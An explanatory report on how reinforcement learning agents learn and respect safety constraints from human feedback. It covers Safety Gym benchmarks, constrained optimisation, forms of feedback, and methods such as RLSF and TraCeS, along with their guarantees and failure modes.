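# Whether reinforcement learning agents respect safety constraints learned from human feedback

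## What a learned safety constraint is

A learned safety constraint is a limit on an artificial agent's behaviour that a statistical model has estimated from people's judgments of what is safe. It replaces a formula that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to favour those that bring more reward. The reward normally describes the task, and the constraint covers what the agent must not do, or must not do too often, while performing it.

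Most of the research uses simulated robots. In a simple case, a small robot drives across a flat floor towards a green circle, its goal, and should stay out of round patches called hazards scattered over the floor. At every time step, it reads its sensors and chooses how hard to drive and how fast to turn. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. One run is an episode, the record of its states and actions is a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of a trajectory is a segment. The return is the total reward the robot collects in one episode.

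The documentation page for this task, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, gives the reward at each step as $r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})$, where $D_{\text{last}}$ and $D_{\text{now}}$ are the distances to the goal one step ago and now, and $\beta$ is a constant. The robot therefore earns reward when it drives towards the goal and loses reward when it drives away. When it reaches the goal, it receives a bonus and the goal moves elsewhere, and this continues until 1,000 steps have passed. Hazards don't affect the reward, so training on reward alone doesn't teach a policy to go around a hazard on the straight line to the goal.

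### The simulated environments

The task comes from Safety Gym, a collection of environments that OpenAI released in 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee. The robots perceive their surroundings mainly through a simulated range sensor with separate channels for goals, hazards and other objects. An untrained robot can therefore detect hazards but has no indication that they matter.

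Safety Gym's three main tasks are Goal, Button and Push. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the collection on a maintained version of the physics simulator and added robots and tasks, including a set of speed-limit tasks. They also made Circle a main task, which Safety Gym had included only as a debugging aid.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
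| Goal | Approaching and reaching a series of goal positions | Entering hazards; at level 2, also disturbing vases, which stand for fragile objects |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is highlighted | Pressing a wrong button, entering hazards, touching moving objects called gremlins |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of goal positions | Entering hazards; at level 2, also touching pillars |
| Circle | Running along a circular path | Crossing walls that cut off part of the circle |
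| Velocity | Moving as fast as possible | Exceeding a speed limit |

The Safety Gym tasks come in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe. In the Goal task, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase that the robot may hit without penalty, and level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

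The true cost is the safety penalty that the simulator computes at each step. In Safety Gym, this is 1 by default if the robot did anything unsafe in that step and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is the number of unsafe steps. According to the documentation for its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, the hazard cost is proportional to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre, so a robot that barely enters the hazard incurs almost no cost. An episode cost of 25 may therefore reflect different behaviour in the two collections.

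Even a "true" safety limit can be a convention. In the speed tasks, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed of an agent trained for a million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not account for safety. The maintainers later revised the limits, roughly doubling the one-legged Hopper's from 0.373 to 0.740 and lowering the Humanoid's from 2.35 to 1.41. These limits give researchers something exact to measure against, but they are not based on accident statistics.

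### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a threshold $d$. In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

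Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory that it produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over many such trajectories. The agent should find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode is at most $d$. Many authors also discount later rewards and costs slightly. Ray and colleagues left the choice of $d$ to each system's designer. Ji and colleagues set it to 25 throughout. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this limit lets the robot spend an average of up to 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode inside hazards.

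A simpler scheme would replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward at each unsafe step. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the problem with this scheme using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and the fares turn out high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues point out that no one can compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. The agent will be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

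A safety constraint differs from a penalty in the reward mainly in which number a person has to supply. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so an algorithm can work on a weighted sum of the two, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Lagrangian methods, the most common kind of constrained training, do this and adjust the weight during training. But a safety engineer can justify a limit on the collision rate to colleagues, and can't justify an exchange rate between collisions and fares.

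Ray and colleagues give two further reasons for the separation. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and a threshold expresses that point directly. They also conjecture that constraints carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

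They also consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem of specification, since a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe agent just as a badly designed reward does. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. This is sound, but the main objection still stands, because learning the cost replaces the designer's errors with those of the people who judge and of the model fitted to their judgments. In 2019 OpenAI still listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem.

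### Hard and soft constraints

The limit in the formula applies to an average cost, so it can treat rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. A robot that avoids hazards in nine episodes and stays in one for 250 steps in the tenth has an average cost of 25, the same as a robot that spends 25 steps in a hazard every episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to this equal treatment and propose a measure based on consecutive unsafe steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, without criticizing it, that a positive threshold permits even very costly states if the agent seldom reaches them.

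*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a constraint hard if its cost threshold is zero and soft if the threshold is positive. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead calls a constraint hard if it must hold in every trajectory and soft if it must hold only on average. The two definitions agree when the threshold is zero, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if every trajectory has zero cost. They differ when the threshold is positive, since limiting the cost of every trajectory to 25 is much stricter than limiting the average cost to 25.

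Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to formulate a safety constraint, including limits that must hold in every episode, limits that must hold at every step, and limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Their survey also states that the probability of an episode containing any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least nine in ten episodes have none, but an average of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

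The 2020 paper covers only hard constraints, partly because safety constraints are often hard. The usual benchmark limit of 25 is soft, so an agent that satisfies it has typically still driven through some hazards.

### When the cost or the threshold is unknown

So far we have assumed that the cost function and the threshold are given. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) argues that for driving, the reward may be easy to specify, for example as time to the destination, but the cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything that nearby cars and pedestrians are doing, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe. Watching a drive and judging its safety is far easier than writing such a function.

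The rater is the person or program that supplies those judgments. In most benchmark experiments, it is a script that reads the simulator's true cost and outputs the label a perfectly consistent person would have given. Labels produced this way are called simulated feedback. The agent has no access to the script or the true cost. During training, a cost model, which is a function fitted to the labels, replaces $c$ in the formula.

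If only the threshold is unknown, the learner has to estimate a single number. Suppose the rater accepts an episode with 18 hazard steps and rejects one with 31. Then the threshold is at least 18 and below 31, and each label on an episode between those counts narrows that range.

Chirra and colleagues study the case in which the cost is unknown but the threshold is known. They argue that a limit on acceptable risk often exists in advance, even when nobody can list every risky act. Their cost model assigns each state-action pair a cost of either 0 or 1. This gives a graze and a crash the same cost, but it means that a threshold of 25 still corresponds to 25 unsafe steps.

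When both the costs and the threshold are unknown, accept-or-reject labels cannot determine the original scale, because doubling every cost and the threshold leaves each episode on the same side of the threshold. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which a fixed scale would be wrong in any case. A car that leaves its lane at low speed to avoid a pothole has behaved acceptably, but the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is unacceptable. Although time outside the lane can be measured in both cases, no single limit on it suits both.

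Researchers have dealt with the missing scale in different ways. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set the threshold at zero and fit a cost model whose total should be zero or less for a safe trajectory and positive for an unsafe one. This is not a hard constraint, because a safe episode's negative cost can offset an unsafe episode's positive cost. Low and colleagues replace the cost threshold with a required share of acceptable episodes, 90 per cent in their main experiments. They used scripts to produce the labels in their benchmark tests and ran one small study with human feedback.

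A robot can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. If the hidden limit is 25, a robot with a cost of 20 in nine out of ten episodes and 500 in the tenth meets the 90 per cent rule, but its average cost is 68, which is above the limit.

### Where adherence can fail

A person's idea of safe conduct influences a robot's actions through a set of labels, a cost model and a policy, and any of the three can fail to reflect that idea.

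Labels may not express what people mean. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats people's preferences as an unknown mixture of several objectives, so a rater who prefers one run to another may be responding to its speed as much as its safety. Labelling rules also discard information. Chirra and colleagues ask raters to reject a segment if it contains even one unsafe state, because looser instructions tend to produce inconsistent answers. The label then records that something went wrong, but not how badly. Simulated feedback hides this kind of problem almost completely. When a script computes the labels from the true cost, they match what they are meant to measure, apart from any noise the researchers add, so a good result on them is no evidence of how well the method would work with people.

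The cost model may not match the labels, or it may match them and still give the wrong average cost. Li and colleagues point out that models fitted to comparisons learn the order of trajectories, whereas the constraint depends on their average cost. Suppose five trajectories have true costs of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 200, and the threshold is 25. A model that estimates 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 ranks them all correctly and puts each on the correct side of the threshold. But the true average is 52, well over the threshold, while the estimated average is 20. Li and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because one collision often leads to more, and the worst trajectories have very large costs.

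A learned constraint can also treat safe behaviour as unsafe. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, a harmless stretch of floor is labelled unsafe if the robot crosses it mostly on its way into hazards. They prove that an ideally fitted model of this type never underestimates the true cost, provided the feedback covers every state and action. A robot trained with such a model would be overly cautious and lose some return.

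The policy may not satisfy the cost model. This can happen even when the cost isn't learned from human labels. In the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, every constrained algorithm received the true cost, yet four of the eight ended above the limit of 25 on the first level of Goal with the Point robot. Unconstrained PPO reached a return of 26.32 at an average cost of 48.20. The Lagrangian version of PPO reached less than half that return, 12.46, and still averaged a cost of 37.62. Each figure comes from ten evaluation runs, so the two algorithms with costs of 26 and 27 may have exceeded the limit by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the two at 33 and 38. Any agent that must learn its constraint trains with algorithms of this kind, so when it exceeds the limit, the fault may lie in the training rather than the human feedback.

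## Choosing what to ask people

A rater can judge a single moment, part of a run or the whole run. A rater can also stop the robot, pick the safer of two runs, nudge the robot in a better direction or write down a rule. These forms of feedback differ in how much work they take and how precisely they locate a fault.

Suppose the robot hits a pillar at step 600 of a 1,000-step run and does nothing else wrong, and that one collision makes a run unacceptable. The table shows what a learner could conclude from each form of feedback. The stop at step 570 and the correction at step 590 are only examples of when a rater might react.

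| What the rater does | Answer for this run | What the learner can conclude about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every step | 1,000 labels, "unsafe" only at step 600 | It happened at step 600 |
| Labels ten segments of 100 steps | "Unsafe" for steps 501–600, "safe" for the rest | It lies within those 100 steps |
| Says at every 20th step whether the run has gone wrong yet | "No" up to step 580, "yes" from step 600 | It lies within steps 581–600 |
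| Labels the whole run | One "unsafe" | It could be anywhere in the run |
| Stops the robot | A stop at step 570 | The rater expected danger after step 570; the collision never happens |
| Picks the safer of this run and a clean one | The clean run | Something in this run was worse, at an unknown step |
| Corrects the robot's direction | "Left" at step 590 | At step 590 the robot was heading too far to the right |
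| Writes a rule | "Don't touch the pillars" | Nothing about this run until a model matches the rule to it |

### Labels on steps, segments and whole runs

When raters label whole runs, a "safe" label is more useful than an "unsafe" one because it means all 1,000 steps were safe, while an "unsafe" label doesn't show which steps were unsafe. Whole-run labels therefore work only if the robot completes some runs safely.

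Chirra and colleagues vary the segment length by task. Their rater watches the entire run, then labels it segment by segment. In the Circle and speed-limit tasks, one label covers the whole episode. In Goal and Push, they needed a label for every step because the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly. They also used single steps in a driving simulator, because an untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have contained a fault.

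Labelling single steps takes far more work than labelling whole runs. For the Point robot in Circle, the method requested one label for each of about 890 runs. In Goal, it requested a label for every step of 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million labels. A script supplied these labels from the true cost. A person labelling one step per second without a break would need three months. Marking the start and end of each contact would be much faster, but someone would still have to watch nearly 8,000 runs.

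Low and colleagues use checkpoints, as in the table's third row. They assume that a run that has gone wrong stays wrong, so a person would only have to name the first bad checkpoint. They also tested, again with simulated feedback, how far apart the checkpoints can be. With 1,000 labelled runs and a cost limit of 25, the two-legged Walker2d robot averaged a cost of 22.6 with checkpoints every 20 steps and 28.0 with checkpoints every 100. The same change lowered the four-legged Ant robot's cost from 16.3 to 14.0. With 5,000 runs and a single label at the end of each, Ant still averaged 16.6, but the running robot HalfCheetah averaged 50.8. How precisely a rater has to locate faults depends on the task, and nobody knows how to predict it.

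### Stopping the robot

A supervisor who watches training can stop the robot before it does any harm. But at the moment of the stop nothing bad has happened yet, so the learner has to infer what the supervisor saw coming. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop as

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi) = 1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big).$$

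Here $s$ is the robot's current state, and $\pi$ is the policy the supervisor believes the robot is following. The expectation is the future cost the supervisor predicts. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight, and $\alpha$ scales the supervisor's overall caution.

Suppose the collision at step 600 has a cost of 1 and $\alpha$ is 1. A supervisor with $\gamma = 0.98$ stops the robot at step 570 with probability 0.42. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the probability is about 0.001 at step 570 and still only 0.10 at step 590. A learner that wrongly uses the lower value would therefore treat a stop at step 570 as a sign of danger within the next few steps, and would place the hazard too close to the robot.

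Poletti and colleagues first tested the method in Safety Gym with five fixed hazards and a script that simulated stops using the formula with $\gamma = 0.8$. After 100 rounds of feedback, the robot collected about five times the reward of the best robot trained on reward alone. This test assumes that supervisors behave as the formula predicts, so the researchers also showed 100 volunteers nine videos of 5,000 steps each. The robot in the videos had learned only to reach its goal, and it hit at most one hazard per video. The volunteers reported whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step.

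The paper plots the answers for four of the videos. In three of them, the median human stop was close to the formula's stop for at least one of four values of $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.98. This is a fairly weak test, because any of the four values could produce a match, and a median hides the differences between people, whereas a robot in training has to interpret one supervisor's stops. The volunteers also judged recordings, and no robot learned from their answers.

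### Comparisons, corrections and written rules

A rater who chooses the safer of two runs doesn't have to decide where "unsafe" begins, so the choice doesn't show whether either run was acceptable. If a run with one collision appears beside a run with two, the rater picks the run with one, and the learner gets no information that this run was also unacceptable.

Comparisons have theoretical support. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they rule out more candidate reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do, because a rater can compare any two runs, while the other forms only relate runs that start from the same state. However, the proof covers only rewards, not the threshold that a constraint also needs.

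Comparisons are also physically easy. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions about a robot rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, against 31.7 for people who guided a robot by hand. Each group had 12 people, and the study was again about rewards. The gap isn't surprising, and it doesn't show how much mental effort people need to compare two long runs for safety.

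*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version of a flawed run. Corrections can be hard to produce because the person has to know how far the robot should have moved. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues ask people only for the direction of the correction. A user who sees a drone flying too high presses "down", and the strength of the correction doesn't matter.

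Their method represents the constraint as a set of numerical weights and starts with a wide range of possible values. It assumes that a correction points, on average, towards behaviour that the user's own constraint would favour, and it discards any set of weights for which that would be false. With $r$ weights, each correction removes at least $1/r$ of the remaining volume of possibilities. In a simulated pendulum task with scripted corrections, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the strength of each correction.

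Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 people to play ten trials of each of two simulation games, one with a drone and one with a robot arm. On average, people succeeded in 89.3 per cent of trials in both games, and successful trials took about 16 corrections. With a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, the success rate was 84.0 per cent and successful trials took about seven corrections. These robots used a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead at every step with a known model of the robot's motion, so the results show that people can give useful directions, but not that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would follow the constraint.

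Most of the failures came from wrong corrections. The method never restores what it has discarded, so one mistake can eliminate the constraint the user had in mind. Another weakness appeared in the drone game, where the drone had to fly through a gate towards targets that were all higher than the gate. Users mostly corrected it near the top edge, so the learned boundary matched that edge but missed the bottom one. Because people correct a robot only where it goes wrong, the learned constraint may be inaccurate in other places that a new task takes the robot.

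A written rule can cover situations that no run has reached yet. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rules about a single state, such as "Don't touch lava", from rules about a whole trajectory, such as a ban on driving after drinking wine or on touching lava more than three times. To check the second kind, a system has to track what happened earlier in the run.

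The system learns from pairs of a run and a rule that the run breaks. One neural network turns the run into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for the rule. Training moves the two lists closer together when the run breaks the rule and further apart when it doesn't. It also makes the match strongest at the final step, where the violation occurs. Another component gives earlier steps a share of the cost, depending on how closely the run up to that point already matches the rule. For "don't touch lava after you touch grass", stepping on grass can carry some cost before the robot gets near lava.

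In a 3D navigation task and a grid world, agents trained this way broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained with the ground-truth cost. This is probably because the ground-truth cost in this setting appears only once the agent breaks the rule, so it gives no early warning. Writing the rule takes little effort if the rater can put the limit into words, but someone has to assemble the training pairs.

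### When to ask

There is little evidence from real people about which form of feedback works best for safety. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots. It found no form that researchers generally preferred, and only one study that measured how safe participants felt. Its experiment, at the German Aerospace Center, kept the form of feedback fixed and varied who decided when to give it.

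Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from their station. Two other robots moved in the background. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept sufficient distance from others, and participants answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group opened the pop-up whenever they liked, while the other got it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Forty-eight people completed the session. The researchers excluded four who gave no feedback, leaving 23 in the first group and 21 in the second.

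People who were prompted for feedback gave more of it than people who chose when to give it (9.2 answers per person against 5.2), and the two groups reported no clear difference in mental workload. But 93 per cent of the prompted answers were positive, against 78 per cent in the other group. The prompted answers also had almost no relation to how safe people said they felt in a questionnaire afterwards. Each additional unit of perceived safety, on the study's normalised scale, multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 1.07 in the prompted group and by about 2.9 in the other. The two slopes differed by 1.0 in log-odds, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The effect is probably real, but the study is too small to show how large it is.

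Coroiu and colleagues' estimates don't support their further suggestion that people who chose when to give feedback were more sensitive to physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone. In the prompted group, greater danger to the participant went with slightly fewer thumbs-ups (coefficient −0.11). The coefficient for the other group was 0.16 higher, which puts it close to zero, and the interval for that difference, from −0.01 to 0.35, includes zero.

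The design may also have favoured the group that chose when to give feedback. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may be inclined to approve. An automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The participants were institute staff, and no robot learned from their answers. The experiment gives good reason to let people report problems when they notice them, but if a system relies only on these reports, silence could mean either that a user is satisfied or that they have stopped paying attention.

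### Which runs to show

Training produces far more runs than anyone can label. Many of them repeat what the cost model has already learned, so researchers try to pick the runs whose labels would improve it most.

Chirra and colleagues show the rater every run that contains at least a set number of novel states. A state is novel if its binary code has never appeared in a labelled run. Their program computes this short code by multiplying the state by a random matrix and keeping only the signs of the result. Similar states usually share a code. As the policy settles down, fewer runs qualify, so the number of questions falls automatically.

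They compared novelty sampling with choosing runs at random and with choosing the runs on which the cost model was least certain. They tried both alternatives with a constant and with a falling number of questions per round. Novelty sampling performed best, even though it used about 1,950 queries on average and the other methods had 2,000. Picking uncertain runs beat picking at random, and a falling number of questions beat a constant one. The comparison used three seeds and simulated feedback. A separate check found that the cost model was less accurate on novel runs. However, novelty sampling never selects a run through familiar states, even if the cost model has misjudged those states.

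Low and colleagues select runs by how uncertain their model is about the total cost. For each step, the model predicts a range of possible costs instead of a single number. Each run's score is the standard deviation of its predicted total cost divided by the mean. A run with a predicted cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.5, while one with a predicted cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.1, so the rater sees the first run. If the model predicts the wrong cost with little uncertainty, the run gets a low score and the error can go uncorrected.

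To find out how much the selection rule matters, they replaced it with random selection on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled runs and eight seeds in each case. Random selection broke the cost limit of 25 on two tasks. On Hopper the average cost was 31.1, against 18.0 with the selection rule. On BallRun, where a ball has to roll along an avenue without leaving it, the cost was 30.8, against 24.3 with the rule. The BallRun result is more reliable, because the cost of random selection on Hopper varied so much between seeds (standard deviation 22.7) that its average could have exceeded the limit by chance.

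On the other ten tasks, both versions stayed within the limit. The selection rule led to a higher return on eight of them, but random selection led to a lower cost on five. Choosing runs carefully seems to protect against occasional failures more than it improves safety in general.

The label counts in the two papers are not comparable. On Hopper, Chirra and colleagues used about 1,925 labelled runs with one label each. Low and colleagues used 1,000 labelled runs, but each could have up to 50 checkpoints, for a total of up to 50,000 answers.

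## Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

Constrained training needs a cost for every step, but one "unsafe" label on a whole run doesn't identify which steps made it unsafe. The cost model has to infer them, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. A single run doesn't contain enough information to do this, but a large set of runs may, because a state that appears only in unsafe runs is more likely to be the cause than one that also appears in safe runs.

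### Why the direct approach fails on long runs

Suppose the cost model gives each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ a probability $p(s,a)$ of being safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so Chirra and colleagues write the probability of a "safe" label as a product over the steps from $i$ to $j$:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which adjusts $p$ to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. Each segment labeled safe adds $-\log P_{\text{safe}}$ to the loss, and each segment labeled unsafe adds $-\log(1-P_{\text{safe}})$.

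On long segments, the product shrinks towards zero. If $p$ is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.00004. The model then predicts that the run is almost certainly unsafe, although it gives every step a high probability of being safe. For $P_{\text{safe}}$ to reach 0.5, $p$ would have to be 0.9993 at every step. An untrained model that gives every step a probability of 0.5 starts with a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of about $10^{-301}$.

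This disrupts training, which relies on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the model changes. For an unsafe run, the loss changes with $\log P_{\text{safe}}$ at a rate of $P_{\text{safe}}/(1-P_{\text{safe}})$. When $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.00004, the rate is also about 0.00004, so the label "unsafe" hardly changes the model. Safe runs push the probabilities up. Once $P_{\text{safe}}$ for an unsafe run reaches 0.999, the rate is 999, and that one run can distort the whole model. Chirra and colleagues measured the gradients with whole-run labels and found that they quickly vanished or exploded. Their test ran for only a few training steps, so it doesn't rule out that a more careful implementation could work.

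### Copying the label to every step

Their own algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), changes the term for unsafe segments. It replaces $1-\prod p$, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, with $\prod(1-p)$, the probability that all of them were. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per step:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\;\sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\;\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

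In practice, each step takes the label of its segment, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict these labels from randomly drawn steps. The new loss, called a surrogate, replaces the original. Chirra and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the original, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low original loss.

The surrogate treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe, which is usually false. The effect shows up in the solution that an ideal classifier would reach:

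$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if $p^*$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The robot might cross a patch of open floor just in front of a hazard 30 times in safe segments and 70 times in unsafe ones, because it often drives on into the hazard. Then $p^*$ is 0.3, and the harmless patch gets a cost of 1. If the labels are correct, the opposite error of giving an unsafe state a cost of 0 cannot occur. Any segment with a step inside the hazard is labelled unsafe, so states inside the hazard have a $p^*$ of 0 and a cost of 1. The learned cost of a policy therefore exceeds its true cost by the average number of steps the policy spends in safe states that the model has marked as unsafe.

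More data can correct the error. If later runs cross the patch 50 more times without entering the hazard, $p^*$ rises to 80/150, or 0.53, and the cost drops to 0. But training teaches the robot to avoid the patch, so those runs may never happen. If the model instead rates a dangerous state as safe, the robot keeps going there and the new labels correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect this asymmetry helps explain why their robots became overly cautious when they kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback. Their test can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the model forgot what it had learned from the discarded labels.

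#### What the guarantee requires

Because the learned cost is never too low, a policy that keeps its average learned cost within the threshold also keeps its average true cost within it. The proof needs three conditions:

- The feedback covers every state and action. For a pair that never appears, the formula for $p^*$ is zero divided by zero.
- The labels are correct.
- The classifier reaches the ideal solution.

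The coverage condition is the hardest to meet. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees the same state twice, so a neural network has to generalise from similar states, and it may assign zero cost to a kind of hazard absent from its training data. Full coverage would also require the robot to enter every hazard at least once, so the guarantee applies only to the finished policy and not during training.

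Occasional labelling errors matter less than the proof implies. If the robot visits a hazard state 100 times and the rater misses 49 of those visits, $p^*$ is 0.49 and the cost is still 1. Errors are a greater risk when they cluster in particular states. A rater is most likely to overlook brief contact with the edge of a hazard, so wrong labels could form a majority there. The experiments used simulated feedback, so they did not test this.

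#### Loosening the threshold

Overestimated costs allow the robot fewer unsafe steps than the designer intended. If the threshold is 25 and the robot spends 15 steps per episode on harmless floor with a learned cost of 1, it can take only 10 truly unsafe steps. Chirra and colleagues suggest adding a constant $\delta$ to the threshold. A $\delta$ of 15 would restore the intended limit, but a $\delta$ of 20 would allow 30 unsafe steps.

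The guarantee holds only if $\delta$ is no larger than the overestimate. Nobody can measure the overestimate without knowing the true cost, and the overestimate changes whenever the policy changes. In the Car robot's Circle task, where the overestimate was relatively large, larger values of $\delta$ led to better performance. A designer would still have to find a suitable $\delta$ by trial and error, which is awkward for a safety limit.

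#### Where the method needs a label for every step

The overestimate is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels for Goal, Push and the driving tasks. When they tried longer segments in Goal with the Point robot, the overestimate was much larger than in Circle, and performance fell sharply.

When a segment has only one step, $\prod(1-p)$ and $1-\prod p$ both equal $1-p$. Goal, Push and driving use one-step segments, so on these tasks RLSF is ordinary classification of individually labelled states. Only the remaining tasks tested its solution to the credit-assignment problem, and in those a simple rule determines which states are unsafe, such as being beyond a boundary or exceeding a speed limit.

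### Estimating when a run goes wrong

RLSF must be given the threshold. For comparison, Low and colleagues built a model that learns the threshold separately from the cost of each step. As noted earlier, accept-or-reject labels can't determine both, and the researchers suspect that this ambiguity contributed to the model's erratic results. The model ended above the true cost limit on seven of 12 tasks.

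Their own method, TraCeS, estimates only the probability that a run has not yet gone wrong. It writes this probability as a product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{acceptable up to step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} f_k .$$

If the probability is 0.96 after step 400 and 0.48 after step 401, the factor for step 401 is 0.5. A recurrent neural network computes the factors and keeps a summary of the run so far, so the robot's first step inside a hazard can lower the probability slightly and its twenty-sixth can lower it a lot. The RLSF cost depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot reflect how many steps the robot has already spent in the hazard.

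Low and colleagues fit the product of many factors directly by maximum likelihood, on episodes of up to 1,000 steps, although it looks like the product that Chirra and colleagues gave up on. They add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they don't let any factor fall below $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009. These measures prevent numerical errors, but 1,000 factors of 0.99 still multiply to 0.00004. The checkpoint labels probably help more. The first checkpoint comes after 20 steps, when 20 factors of 0.99 multiply to 0.82, and training works well in that range. The results with a single label at the end of each run fit this explanation, because two of the four tasks then ended above the limit.

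#### A budget of 0.105

Constrained training needs costs that add up over an episode, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The cost of a step is $\tilde c_t = -\log f_t$, which is 0 for a harmless step and grows as the factor falls. With the 90 per cent satisfaction rate that Low and colleagues require, the average probability of an acceptable run should be at least 0.9. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. A policy therefore meets the requirement, according to the model, if

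$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big] \le -\log 0.9 \approx 0.105 .$$

This has the same form as the constrained problem at the start of the report, so standard algorithms can solve it. A step with a factor of 0.99 has a cost of 0.010, so ten such steps use nearly all of the budget. A single step with a factor of 0.5 has a cost of 0.69, more than six times the budget.

The inequality makes the rule stricter than it looks. Suppose the model gives nine runs a 0.999 probability of being acceptable and a tenth run a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.90, which meets the requirement, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the budget. With predictions this confident, the policy would stay within the budget only if no more than about two runs in 100 were bad. Low and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the two requirements but acknowledge that the bound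 can be very loose for long episodes.

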